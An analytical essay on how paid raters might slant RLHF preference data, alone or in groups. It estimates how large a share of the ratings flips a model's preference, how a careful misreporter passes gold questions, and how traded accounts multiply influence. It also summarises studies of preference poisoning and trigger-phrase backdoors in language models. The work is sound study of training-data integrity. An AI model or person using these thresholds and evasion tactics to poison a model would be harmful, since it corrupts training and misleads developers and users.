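*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple contract in which the developer pays a base sum, plus a bonus if the rater passes a test on gold questions. Suppose there are 20 gold questions, the pass mark is 15 and the bonus is $20. A rater who reads carefully gets each question right 95% of the time, and one who doesn't read gets it right half the time. The rater would need $12 to make up for the effort of reading every task, and $6 for reading half of them.

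| Share of tasks she reads carefully | Chance of passing | Expected bonus minus effort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0.41 |
| 50% | 52% | $4.31 |
| 80% | 95% | $9.39 |
| All | over 99.9% | $7.99 |

The bonus deters random clicking, but the rater does better reading 80% of the tasks than all of them, because the last fifth of her effort costs $2.40 and adds only about $1 to her expected bonus. More gold questions would narrow this gap. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that it narrows faster if pay rises steadily with measured quality instead of jumping at a pass mark. When there are already many checks, quadrupling them cuts the developer's loss to about a quarter under steadily rising pay, but only to somewhat under half with a pass mark.

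The golden-questions paper also recommends using questions that have a highly certain answer, so that a wrong answer indicates carelessness, and that resemble ordinary tasks, so that raters can't pick them out. In experiments on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants, Liu and colleagues found that such questions revealed raters' behaviour better than the instructed checks common in surveys.

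In the same example, a strategic misreporter reads everything because she needs to find the comparisons she cares about. She gives the accepted answer wherever it is obvious and misreports only where people disagree, so she passes more than 99.9% of the time and collects the bonus. To have much chance of catching her, a developer would need gold questions on the contested topics, with answers settled by its own guidelines.

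In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues propose another check, based on whether a rater's answers are consistent with one another. This suits preference data, where a rater may disagree with an expert only because their tastes differ. The check would catch raters who answer at random, but a rater with a fixed agenda could be more consistent than an honest one who finds the choice difficult. The paper distinguishes its raters, who misreport at random, from those in Hao and Duan's earlier work, who misreport to sway the combined result. Its remedies address carelessness, so their success would not be evidence that swaying the result had become harder.

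### Who might want to change the model

Some raters care about what AI systems will do. In the union survey, 74% of respondents were concerned about AI spreading disinformation, 54% about surveillance and 47% about its use to suppress free speech. One Outlier worker regretted that the work would end up serving warfare and "the police state". These concerns give raters a reason to think about the finished model, but not necessarily to lie. A rater who worries about disinformation can mark false answers down, which is what her employer wants anyway.

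A rater may have more reason to misreport on contested political topics, where her instructions may call for neutrality and she may think neutrality is wrong. But she can only do so if she is given prompts on those topics. One GlobalLogic worker said that her tasks now change completely from day to day. A rater in that position could wait a long time for a prompt on a particular topic, such as wind farms.

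Professional interests are easier to pursue, because vendors assign experts to questions in their own field. A doctor, for example, might compare two answers to a patient, one recommending an appointment and the other a home remedy. Doctors as a group gain if chatbots send people to clinics, but they also have good medical reasons for caution. One evaluator told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a model had recommended ginkgo for tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder, and called the recommendation completely false. An honest expert and a self-interested one would both reject that answer, and in less obvious cases a reviewer without medical training would struggle to tell the two experts apart. The expert may not be sure of her own motive. Higher pay discourages misreporting, though, because she has more to lose if the vendor drops her.

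The most direct conflict arises when raters think they are training their own replacements. In the survey, 36% believed this about their own jobs and 52% about other people's. A California analyst working through Mercor described training a model to make hiring decisions as a recruiter would. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* includes Bisma Farooq, a freelance journalist in India who took an AI-training job because her reporting didn't cover her bills. Her case shows why the motive to misreport may have little effect, since the people most exposed to automation may also be the ones who can least afford to lose the rating work.

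Some employees resist through the data they provide when their bosses ask them to write down what they know. Caixin Global's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026) describes a Chinese tool called anti-distillation.skill, which replaces the valuable parts of the knowledge documents employees hand over with "correct but useless nonsense", while the employee keeps the real version. The tool drew more than 4 million views, but view counts don't measure how many people submitted an altered document. *Anti-distill Skill*, by the tool's author, kokimemo, presents it as a way to keep an employee's professional core from becoming company property.

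A rater could try something similar by preferring the weaker answers to questions about her own trade, but the Chinese employees have a safer way to resist. Each hands over a document that is accurate but incomplete, and a manager may not know what is missing. A rater has to repeatedly choose the worse of two visible answers while somebody scores her choices. The employees are also trying to withhold their expertise, which is a more modest aim than getting a model to behave a certain way.

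### Has any rater done it?

There appears to be no public case of a paid rater mislabelling answers to change a language model, whether for political reasons or as a labour protest. The nearest incidents involve people who were not raters. PC Gamer's *Still cringing about your first internship?* describes how an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, sabotaged one of its AI projects. Meta employees who objected to mouse-tracking software in May 2026 used flyers, a petition and a union drive, according to The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026).

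Raters with grievances have also acted openly. Silva reports that workers who train AI for Meta at Covalen in Dublin went on strike in January 2026 over union recognition, pay and redundancy terms. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* describes the Data Labelers Association's campaign for better conditions in Kenya. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's interviewees spoke of skipped tasks, burnout and organising, but none described spoiling data. Strikes and petitions need public attention to work, so they are easier to find than sabotage, which has to go unnoticed. A rater who had spoiled data would also be unlikely to tell an interviewer.

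Several features of the job would keep a case of strategic misreporting hidden. Non-disclosure agreements discourage raters from talking. A vendor that finds biased ratings has a commercial reason to remove them quietly instead of alerting the client. The vendor may also mistake strategic misreporting for ordinary cheating. The leaked Scale spreadsheets that TechRepublic describes separated "high quality" contractors from those suspected of "cheating", and a rater with a political agenda could easily have ended up in the second group without anybody asking about her motive. Some entries listed contractors whom Scale had banned by mistake.

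The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are none. If one act of sabotage in a hundred became public, there would be a 37% chance that 100 such acts had all stayed secret. The absence is stronger evidence against crude sabotage by large numbers of raters. Spam on that scale at Scale AI was documented in internal memos, and former colleagues were willing to talk to a reporter about it. Hundreds of raters spoiling data in protest would probably have left similar evidence. One careful rater who passed her gold questions and misreported on a few dozen contested prompts would leave almost nothing for anyone to leak.

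## How far one paid rater can move the trained model

Whether a careful rater who escapes notice would change the model depends largely on how many other people judge the same kind of question. The Bradley-Terry formula gives a rough estimate of the rater's effect.

### From a share of the ratings to a change in the model

Suppose honest raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and a share $f$ of the ratings comes from people who always choose B. Only the honest ratings ever favour A, so A wins a fraction $(1-f)p$ of the comparisons. The best-fitting reward gap is the log-odds of that fraction:

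$$r_A - r_B = \log\frac{(1-f)\,p}{1-(1-f)\,p}$$

The table below uses $p = 0.7$. The last column assumes that the model initially gives A and B equally often and that $\beta$, which sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model, is 0.5.

| Who always chooses B | Share of comparisons A wins | Reward gap | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 0.85 | 84% |
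| One rater in 40 | 68% | 0.77 | 82% |
| One rater in 10 | 63% | 0.53 | 74% |
| One of only four raters on the topic | 52.5% | 0.10 | 55% |

In a pool of about 40 raters, the size of InstructGPT's in 2022, one rater narrows the gap by less than a tenth. In a pool of four, she nearly closes it. These figures assume that everyone does the same amount of work. A rater's influence depends on her share of the ratings, so a fast rater who supplies a tenth of the comparisons on a topic has the influence shown in the third row, however many colleagues she has.

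The formula doesn't depend on the rater's motive, so someone who always picks B because she sincerely thinks it is better has exactly the same effect. A rater gains something by lying only if her honest ratings would sometimes have favoured A.

When $f$ is small, the gap shrinks by roughly $f/(1-p)$, so one rater has the most effect where the other raters agree most. At $p = 0.95$, one rater in 40 cuts the gap from 2.94 to 2.53. The model then gives B more than twice as often, but still only 0.6% of the time, up from 0.3%.

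### Tipping a close question

Suppose honest raters choose answer A over answer B in a fraction $p$ of their ratings, and one strategic rater, who supplies a fraction $f$ of all ratings, always chooses B. A loses its majority once $(1-f)p$ drops below one half, which happens when $f$ exceeds $1 - 0.5/p$. For $p = 0.7$ the threshold is 29%. For $p = 0.51$ it is about 2%, so one rater in 40, with 2.5% of the ratings, can reverse the result when honest raters are almost evenly split.

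The rater has only a small effect on the 51–49 question. She moves the score gap from 0.04 to −0.01, so the trained model gives A about 49% of the time instead of 52%. The change of sign matters a great deal only if the developer always takes the higher-scoring answer. Some training methods come close to this by sampling many answers and keeping the one that scores highest. Even then, real answers differ in many ways, and a gap of 0.01 will rarely decide which one is kept.

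Raising the drift penalty $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 slightly reduces the effect of one rater in 40, who then lowers A's frequency on the 70–30 question from 70% to 68%.

The formula also treats each question separately, which is a larger omission. A reward model learns features that many prompts share, so a rater who always picks the answer that favours wind power may also raise the scores of answers that favour solar power. She may also train the model to score confident or short answers higher, if the answers she picked happened to share that trait. Honest ratings spread in the same way. Thousands of choices that reward balance on other political questions will pull the wind farm answer back towards balance, even if none of those raters saw a prompt about wind farms, so she can't easily predict the net effect.

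### How many people share the work

Published rater pools differ in size by more than a hundredfold. The open dataset described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, with three to five for each sample. MultiPref, a research dataset that *ResponseRank* (2025) uses, had 227 raters and four ratings per comparison, two of them from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

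Suppose a million users ask the 70–30 question and every rater does an equal share of the work. In a pool of 40 raters, one who always chooses B causes about 23,000 more users to get B. In a pool of 227 the figure is about 3,900, and in a pool of 6,400 it is about 140.

A large pool of raters limits each rater's influence much more on common topics than on rare ones, because vendors match raters to subjects and languages. A project with thousands of raters may have only four who can judge questions about Icelandic tax law, and each of them has a quarter of the influence on that topic.

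Michigan Public (2023) reported an older and even larger figure for Google, at least 10,000 raters worldwide, but they rated search results and advertisements. For chatbot training, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives rule-of-thumb figures of three raters per pair and a final dataset of 100,000 to 500,000 pairs. If a rater rates 20 pairs an hour (an invented rate) for 29 hours a week, she produces 5,800 ratings in ten weeks. That is about 2% of the ratings in a dataset of 100,000 pairs and 0.4% in one of 500,000.

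### When several people judge the same pair

For most InstructGPT comparisons, OpenAI collected a rating from only one contractor, so no other rating of the same pair could offset hers. *ResponseRank* also trains on one randomly chosen rating out of MultiPref's four, to imitate typical RLHF data collection. Where developers collect several ratings of a pair and use all of them, a lone misreporter can lose most of her influence on that pair.

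*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes discarding response pairs on which fewer than 70% of raters agree. With three raters, a two-to-one split is 67% agreement, so a pair is kept only if all three agree. One misreporter can therefore get a pair thrown out, but she can't reverse its label by herself.

On the 70–30 question, if all raters are honest and choose independently, about 93% of the pairs that survive the filter favour A. If one rater in 40 always chooses B, she sits on 7.5% of the three-person panels, and the figure falls to 91%. About 3,700 more users in a million then get B, compared with 23,000 without the filter. But the filter achieves this largely by deleting honest disagreement, so a view that 30% of raters hold ends up with 7% of the surviving data. On a 51–49 question, it discards three-quarters of the comparisons, and one rater in 40 can still change which answer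 wins among the rest.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* uses a gentler filter. For each sample, it keeps the three ratings that agree most about how strongly one answer beats the other, and leaves the sample out of reward-model training if those three differ by more than two points. If four raters roughly agree and a fifth takes the extreme opposite view, the filter removes the fifth rating. A rating exaggerated by only a point or two would usually stay in the data.

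### How much training still depends on human comparisons

InstructGPT got its reward from a model trained on human comparisons. Developers now have several alternatives. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training on checkable tasks, such as maths problems with known solutions, and on rubrics, written criteria that an AI judge applies to each answer. Developers can also have an AI system make the comparisons.

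Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) still lists reward modelling as a stage of training, but it emphasises checkable rewards and model-generated rewards. It doesn't specify how much weight human comparisons get. No large developer appears to have published that figure for its current models, so any percentage for 2025 or 2026 would be a guess.

Cost is one reason to expect the share of feedback from humans to fall. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human-labelled comparison costs about $1.30 and an AI-generated one about a cent. They trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on one kind of data or the other. A few hundred dollars' worth of AI-labelled data produced most of the improvement. For general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best AI-labelled result for two of the three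 models. For summarisation, it did not match AI-labelled data at any budget they tested.

An AI judge scored all these results, which could favour models trained on AI labels. To check it, two of Banerjee and colleagues judged 50 comparisons per task themselves, and the AI agreed with each of them about as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring, though 50 comparisons is not many. The price used for human labels comes from a 2022 project and would be far too low for doctors or lawyers, so the ratio may understate the incentive to replace expert raters.

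If human comparisons supply only a fifth of the reward, and everything else favours A as strongly as the honest raters do, the effect of one rater in 40 falls from 23,000 users in a million to about 4,300. But a developer that buys fewer human comparisons may also hire fewer people. If it halves both the weight of human data and the number of raters, each remaining rater has as much influence as before. At Banerjee and colleagues' price, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons, and one person making 20 comparisons an hour could finish them in less than two weeks.

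Raters' choices can also influence the trained model through an AI judge. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric ranks the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. A rater who misreports her preference could alter the criteria for reports she never reads. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback stands in for human raters across 200,000 training prompts. Any bias it learned from the original raters would affect the feedback on all those prompts without any further human judgments.

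Developers also reuse datasets. *EnGRICH* (2026) takes 12,000 of its 60,000 training pairs from the HelpSteer3 family of datasets, and Banerjee and colleagues also train on HelpSteer3 data. A rater on an open dataset may therefore influence several models, including some whose developers had no part in checking her work.

Developers have probably moved furthest from human comparisons in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer. No program can settle the contested questions that would interest a strategic rater, such as whether a chatbot should recommend a wind farm, so human judgement is among the hardest to replace there. A developer can still write its own rubric for these questions and have an AI judge apply it.

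### Google's statement about its raters

In September 2025, Google told the Guardian that the scores its quality raters give help measure how well its systems work "but do not directly impact our algorithms or models" (quoted in Tangermann, *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*). If that is true of everyone who rates Gemini's answers, a strategic rater on those projects has no direct way to influence training.

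Google had earlier made a similar statement to Engadget, reported in *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but are useful in aggregate. Google also says on a help page that responses from people who rate search results help evaluate changes but don't directly affect how results rank. The 2025 wording goes further by mentioning models.

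The statement does not rule out indirect influence. If raters compare two versions of Gemini and Google releases the winner, their judgements affect what users get. The formula applies here too, but the sign matters more than in training because only one version wins. One rater in 40 could reverse a 51–49 result. But she would be choosing between two complete models, and the one she prefers on wind power may be worse on other things she cares about.

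It is also unclear who counts as a "quality rater". *Efficient Exploration at Scale* shows that people's feedback trained a Gemini-based reward model, but they may have worked under a different arrangement. Tangermann describes GlobalLogic contractors who correct Gemini's mistakes, including one who described editing answers about bladder cancer treatment. Neither account contradicts Google, since a company can collect corrections in order to evaluate a model. Another GlobalLogic rater said the workers didn't know where their output went or what it was for. A rater in that position can't tell whether misreporting would change the model, a test score or nothing.

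### Why a little poisoned data can do so much

In some poisoning experiments, a tiny amount of bad data changes a model's behaviour completely, which seems to contradict these small effects.

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention a chosen target, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative light. They added 3,500 preference pairs to one public dataset of 349,000 (about 1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (about 5%), then trained an 11-billion-parameter model. In 18 of 24 cases, the wanted mentions became more common over three rounds of training and reached at least 10% of test answers. In 10 of the 12 cases with a positive message, they reached at least 95%, even on prompts unrelated to the target.

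The reward model stayed just as accurate on ordinary comparisons, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the problem. It also scored the poisoned answers higher than the answers people had originally chosen, although its training data did not include that comparison. This is good evidence that biased choices can affect how the model scores answers beyond the pairs that contain them.

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) altered 3% of a preference dataset so that models would mention a particular brand or political topic when the prompt contained a cue. Across 22 models, the average rise in mentions ranged from less than 1 percentage point to more than 80, and larger models weren't reliably safer.

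Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data between 0.01% and 5%, and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line with the share. They concluded that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can have a substantial impact, but their fitted line for the model Llama-3-8B and the brand Tesla shows only a small effect at very small shares. Altering 0.1% of the data raises the mention rate from about 0.06% to 0.07%, altering 1% raises it to 0.25%, and altering 3% raises it to about 4.5%. By this estimate, a rater who supplied a fraction of a percent of the ratings would raise the mention rate only slightly.

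In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the training data. They planted documents in the pretraining text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. With 250 documents, every model produced gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, and with 100, none did. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The number of poisoned examples was again the main factor when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

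This probably doesn't hold for ordinary ratings, and the influence formula suggests why. If it did hold, a large pool would offer little protection. A trigger phrase appears only in the poisoned examples, so the attacker supplies all the data on prompts that contain it. Her $f$ there is close to 1, and clean data about other things barely changes that. By contrast, a rater who wants one-sided answers about wind farms competes with every honest rater who judges a similar prompt. Her influence depends on her share of those judgements, which shrinks as honest ratings on the topic increase.

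Fu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned comparisons within datasets of fixed size, so the number of poisoned comparisons rose with the share. Their results therefore don't settle which of the two is decisive in preference training. Souly and colleagues didn't test comparisons, or whether the behaviour they planted would survive a realistic course of later training. In one of their experiments, further clean training weakened it.

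### Choosing an answer and writing one

The attackers in these experiments could write or edit training data. An ordinary rater only picks between two model-written answers to a prompt someone else chose, so she can't reward a mention of Coca-Cola if neither answer contains one.

Baumgärtner and colleagues estimate that someone who could corrupt only the reward model's data would probably fail unless the untouched model already mentioned the target in more than about 5% of its answers. If a brand appears in one answer in 1,000, a rater who judges 5,800 pairs would see it about 12 times.

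The wind farm question may be rare, even though both kinds of answer to it are common. If one prompt in 100 concerned wind power, the rater would see 58 relevant pairs in ten weeks. She would need more than six years to judge 2,000 of them, the number Baumgärtner and colleagues added to their smaller dataset.

A second test by Fu and colleagues is closer to what a rater can do, because it left the answers unchanged and reversed the recorded choices on 5% of the pairs. On prompts with a cue, the models' helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points and their honesty scores by less than 12, so false choices alone can do damage. But Fu and colleagues also added the cue to the prompts, which meant that no honest ratings of prompts with the cue opposed the reversed choices. A rater would need a cue that already occurs in her prompts, and honest raters would be judging those prompts too.

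Some raters write text as well as choosing between responses. Coyne notes that OpenAI scored applicants for the InstructGPT work partly on answers they wrote to sensitive prompts. *EnGRICH* trains on critiques derived from people's written comments as well as on their choices. Souly and colleagues observe that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, but add that the practicality of this is less well studied. A rater who writes answers for the model to learn from can introduce something the model would never have produced. But her text is easier to review than a click, because a reader can see that it is one-sided.

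### Whether it is worth the risk

One reason to doubt the threat is that a single rater has too little influence to make misreporting worth the risk. KQED reported that Google raters employed by Appen earned $14 to $14.50 an hour for at most 29 hours a week, or slightly over $400. Suppose a rater thinks that misreporting carries a 2% risk of losing ten weeks' work, or about $4,000. The expected cost is $80. The 2% and the ten weeks are invented, but they show how a small risk could deter someone with a mild preference about chatbots, since few people would pay $80 to make one answer slightly more common.

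But if the developer has no gold questions on the contested topics the rater cares about, her risk of being caught might be one in a thousand, which would lower the expected cost to $4. A rater who would have misreported without being paid to may still hold back because she doesn't know how low the risk is.

A rater might misreport because she enjoys choosing the answer she agrees with, whatever effect it has on the model. People similarly vote in national elections out of duty, habit or a wish to express their beliefs, although one vote almost never decides the result. The comparison is limited, because voters do what their community asks of them, often in company, and can talk about it afterwards, while a rater who misreports breaks her instructions in secret. A sense of duty will usually lead her to do the job properly.

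A more persuasive reply is that she may care about the users. In a pool of 40 raters, she causes about 23,000 users in a million to get B instead of A. If she values each of those changes at more than a third of a cent, the total exceeds $80. In a pool of 6,400, she affects only about 140 users in a million, so she would have to value each change at nearly 60 cents to reach the same total. Someone who believes that an answer about vaccines or abortion could alter a life might easily value it that much. If she thinks her ratings have only a one-in-ten chance of being used to train a model, she would have to value each change ten times as much.

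A rater's commitments might lead her to misreport, but they don't give her any more influence. A developer can tolerate a few raters who misreport, whatever their reasons, if each has only 0.016% of the total influence, but not if it relies on four specialists. Professional or political commitments may also be strongest among specialists.

Raters who misreport in opposite directions also partly cancel each other out. If one of 40 raters always chooses B and another always chooses A, A wins 69% of the comparisons on the 70–30 question, close to the 70% it would win if both were honest. The threat to a developer is greater when misreporters favor the same answer, whether or not they coordinate.

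## Whether paid raters can act together

Raters who misreport in the same direction combine their shares of the ratings. By the influence formula, a group that always chooses answer B reverses a 70–30 preference for answer A once it supplies more than 29% of the ratings. In a pool of 40 raters who share the work equally, that takes 12 raters, while reversing a 55–45 preference takes only four.

| Size of the pool | Raters needed to reverse 70–30 | Raters needed to reverse 55–45 |
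|---|---|---|
| 4 (specialists on a rare topic) | 2 | 1 |
| 40 (InstructGPT) | 12 | 4 |
| 227 (MultiPref) | 65 | 21 |
| 6,400 (HelpSteer3-Preference) | 1,829 | 582 |

These counts assume that each honest rater picks A 70% (or 55%) of the time. If 28 of the 40 always prefer A and the other 12 always prefer B, those 12 gain nothing by conspiring, because they would choose B anyway. To make B the majority choice, they would have to persuade nine colleagues to vote against their own preference. A group can also change the model without reversing the majority, since four colluders in 40 have the same influence as one rater who supplies a tenth of the ratings.

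### Where raters could meet

Most research on contact between crowd workers concerns Amazon Mechanical Turk and is about ten years old. *The Communication Network Within the Crowd* (Yin, Gray and colleagues, 2016) mapped who talks to whom by asking more than 10,000 workers to report their contacts. Vaughan, a co-author, said in a talk that a large percentage of workers seemed to be independent, but that there was a substantial network among the rest. About 59% of the workers surveyed used at least one online forum.

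Much of this contact is ordinary mutual help. Gray, Ali and colleagues (2016) found in *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* that workers help each other find good tasks and handle the administrative parts of the job. LaPlante and Silberman describe a forum that LaPlante, a professional crowd worker, was building with other workers, who would own it and run it democratically. They expected the forum to improve the quality of the work. Contact between raters is therefore not evidence of collusion, but raters who wanted to collude could use existing channels.

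People who train language models have such channels too. The strike at Covalen and the Data Labelers Association's campaign for better conditions show that they can organise openly. Raters who share an office could also agree on a plan in person, which would leave no messages for a vendor to find.

### The trade in accounts

One person who controls 12 accounts doesn't need accomplices. Reporters for AlgorithmWatch found people using Facebook and WhatsApp to trade accounts for AI training work, including accounts on Outlier, CrowdGen and Prolific. Outlier's pay varies by country, so a worker in Kenya or India can earn more through an account registered in Europe or North America. Some workers buy an account. Others use someone else's account and split the pay. One Kenyan worker said the Canadian owner of his account gave him half.

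The reporters posed as a resident of Spain and let a man called Felix start opening an Outlier account with their Spanish phone number. He used a residential proxy, which makes internet traffic appear to come from a home in another country. Outlier texted the phone and then asked for photo ID. The reporters stopped there, so the test doesn't show whether Outlier would have approved the account. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day. Another seller took $100 from the reporters, asked for $50 more and never handed over an account, so advertisements are a poor guide to how many usable accounts exist.

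A third man, Mugo, said that he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. He is the source for that figure, and he also claimed to have a job at a Scale AI company that had already left Kenya. If he was telling the truth, he had enough accounts to reverse a 70–30 preference in any pool of fewer than 140 accounts. But all 40 would have had to be on the same project, and his accounts were spread across subjects including maths, physics and chemistry.

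Everyone the reporters dealt with seemed to want money, and none expressed any interest in what the models learned. The trade in accounts still weakens one safeguard. When a developer limits how much each rater contributes, the limit applies to each account, and one person could buy several. At $70 each, the first price a seller gave the reporters, 12 accounts would cost $840.

Outlier says it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts. An American student who works for Outlier in Germany said the company had started banning significantly more people. That may be an improvement since 2018, when *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues) reported that platforms defended poorly against cheating and manipulated results.

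### What makes coordination difficult

Workers on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, so a group can all pick the same one. A vendor that assigns tasks at random makes this harder. If three raters judge each pair and 12 people in a pool of 40 collude, two or more colluders will judge the same pair about 21% of the time. In a pool of 6,400, this happens about once in 100,000 pairs, which makes copying almost useless.

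Random assignment does much less to stop a group from steering a model. Its members need only a shared rule, such as choosing whichever answer favours wind power. Each member can apply the rule alone to the prompts she gets, so they don't need to see the same pairs.

Such a group must be working on the model of the company it wants to target. Outlier doesn't name its clients, although AlgorithmWatch reports that documents point to Google and Meta. Raters who share information are more likely to identify a client than a rater working alone. Confidentiality terms discourage these conversations, but raters already breaking a vendor's rules may ignore them. One Kenyan worker sent the reporters images that included dates and project names.

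Turnover may be a bigger obstacle. The same worker had been using an Italian account until the project ended, and another worker had no tasks that week on his Canadian account. By the time raters form a group, they may be on different projects or have no work at all.

Each new member also adds to the risk of exposure. If each of 12 raters has an independent 2% risk of being caught, there is a 22% chance that the vendor catches at least one, whose messages could expose the others. A rater who colludes to save effort gets paid for less work, but one who colludes to change a model would enjoy the result even if she left the lying to the others, so she has less reason to take the risk.

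### Groups that shared answers to avoid work

The best-documented case of collusion among paid workers involved product ratings. In *Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing*, KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen (2014) used a large e-commerce company's data on 123 participants who scored 20 products from 1 to 10. Afterwards, 36 admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to 11 people. One member usually rated the products, and the others copied the scores with small changes to avoid detection. The paper calls this collusion "non-adversarial" because the colluders wanted to be paid without working and didn't care how the products scored.

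The figure of about 30% is not an estimate of how common collusion is, because the sample contained an unusually high proportion of colluders and the company knew of no collusion in the parts of the surveys it did not release.

The copying changed the results even though nobody intended it to. In one example, two independent participants gave a product 2 and 3, while three colluders all gave it 5. The average is 3.3 if the colluders count as one opinion and 4.0 if they count as three. Collusion shifted the average score by more than 5% for at least half the products, and by 18% for the worst affected.

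Chen, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Collusion-Proof Result Inference in Crowdsourcing*, describe two other forms of collusion. Workers may solve a task together and all submit the same answer, or one person may submit the same answer from several accounts. They examined a dataset in which Mechanical Turk workers sorted websites into age categories, and found 21 groups of repeated answers. They suspected collusion in 11 of them because removing the repeated answers made the combined results more accurate. None of the workers had admitted to colluding, and the researchers had to add ten artificial colluders to the data to measure how well their method detects collusion.

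Counts of suspected colluders can depend heavily on how a method models honest workers. Song, Liu and Zhang (2021), in *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks*, tested their method on bird photographs that 39 workers had labelled. The method flagged 446 of the 741 possible pairs of workers as colluding when it used the simplest model of honest mistakes, and none when it used the most flexible one.

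People coordinate to change an outcome when they have a stake in it. Song and colleagues cite a 2004 incident in which Amazon's Canadian site accidentally revealed the names of thousands of anonymous book reviewers. Friends, relatives and competitors of the books' authors had written many of the reviews. Those reviewers knew which book they were helping or harming, whereas paid raters often don't know what their ratings will help or harm. Nothing in the studies of paid workers or the investigation of traded accounts points to a group that wanted to change a model's behaviour.

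### How a group can profit from agreement checks

A 20-cent bonus for matching a randomly chosen colleague gives a lone rater with a minority view a reason to hide it, but a large enough group can make its own answer the one more likely to earn the bonus. The table shows what happens in a pool of 40 raters when a group agrees always to choose B on the 70–30 question.

| Size of the group | A's share of the comparisons | Chance that a group member's B earns the bonus | Chance that an honest rater's A earns the bonus |
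|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 30% (for any rater who picks B) | 70% |
| 4 | 63% | 35% | 63% |
| 12 | 49% | 50% | 48% |
| 20 | 35% | 64% | 34% |

With 12 members, the group takes the majority away from A, and its answer, B, starts to pay better than the honest one. Raters who only want the bonus then have a reason to switch to B, so the group's influence can grow without further recruiting.

A group that only wants money does best when everybody joins. If all 40 raters agree to pick the shorter answer, each earns the full $20 on 100 comparisons without reading anything. If they work honestly and each picks A 70% of the time, they match on 58% of comparisons and earn $11.60.

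Dong, Li and Wang (2021) point out in *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* that if all workers coordinate their answers, a platform that estimates accuracy from agreement will rate every worker as fully accurate. They note that some payment schemes can prevent collusion, but only among workers who calculate their best strategy exactly. In simulations by Song and colleagues, a standard method for estimating workers' skill tended to rate colluders as experts because their labels matched so often.

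Discarding disputed pairs doesn't solve the problem. When 12 of the 40 raters collude, B leads 53 to 47 among the pairs on which three raters agree, a slightly bigger lead than without the filter.

### What copied answers give away

Workers who copy answers also copy the mistakes. If two independent workers each answer ten questions with three possible answers, and each is right half the time, they will give identical answers to all ten about once in 18,000 attempts, by the formula Chen and colleagues use. Two who are each right 95% of the time will do so in 36% of attempts. Identical answers are therefore much more suspicious when they contain many errors.

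KhudaBukhsh and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in opinions by comparing how far each pair of participants differed from the average on every product. Their method caught about 95% of the known colluders. About 14% of the people it flagged had not admitted to colluding, though some may have been hiding it. When the researchers counted each detected group as one person, the largest remaining error in a product's average was under 3%.

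A group trying to steer the result would be harder to detect than raters who copy each other out of laziness. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues expect its members to rate most items close to the average and save extreme scores for their targets. Suppose two members each differ from the average by 2 points on 18 products, in unrelated directions, and both score the other two products 4 points below average. Their similarity on the paper's measure is about 0.31, far below the 0.85 needed to flag them. The high detection rate for lazy copying is therefore weak evidence of how easily a developer could find a careful group with an agenda.

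The product ratings show that collusion can be detected without known correct answers when most people are independent, although Dong and colleagues claim this is impossible. *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) gives a method for estimating workers' error rates even if almost half of them collude perfectly. Larger groups are harder to deal with. In Song and colleagues' simulations, detection failed when five of ten workers gave the same wrong answer every time. They think this case is very unlikely in practice and point out that gold questions would easily expose such a group.

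On contested questions such as the wind farm, raters who share a conviction can make the same correlated choices without ever communicating. A developer can use the correlation to decide whose ratings to examine, but would need other evidence, such as messages or linked accounts, to show that the raters had conspired.

### Changing the instructions for everyone

A supplier or project manager could get the same effect without the raters conspiring, by telling them all to prefer answers that make a clear recommendation. If only 12 of 40 raters always followed this instruction and the rest ignored it, B would overtake A on the 70–30 question. On Coyne's extension view, the raters wouldn't be misreporting, because they would be doing what they believed the developer wanted. They would probably also agree with each other more often. A large pool wouldn't help if the same manager instructed everyone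 in it.

There is some evidence that one instruction from a supplier can influence many ratings. Andrew Lauzon described an instruction at GlobalLogic to ask Gemini when unsure, which would have pulled every rater who followed it towards Gemini's answer. The instruction looks like a way to save time and is not evidence of a plan to slant the model. It is not known whether any supplier has deliberately changed instructions to do that.

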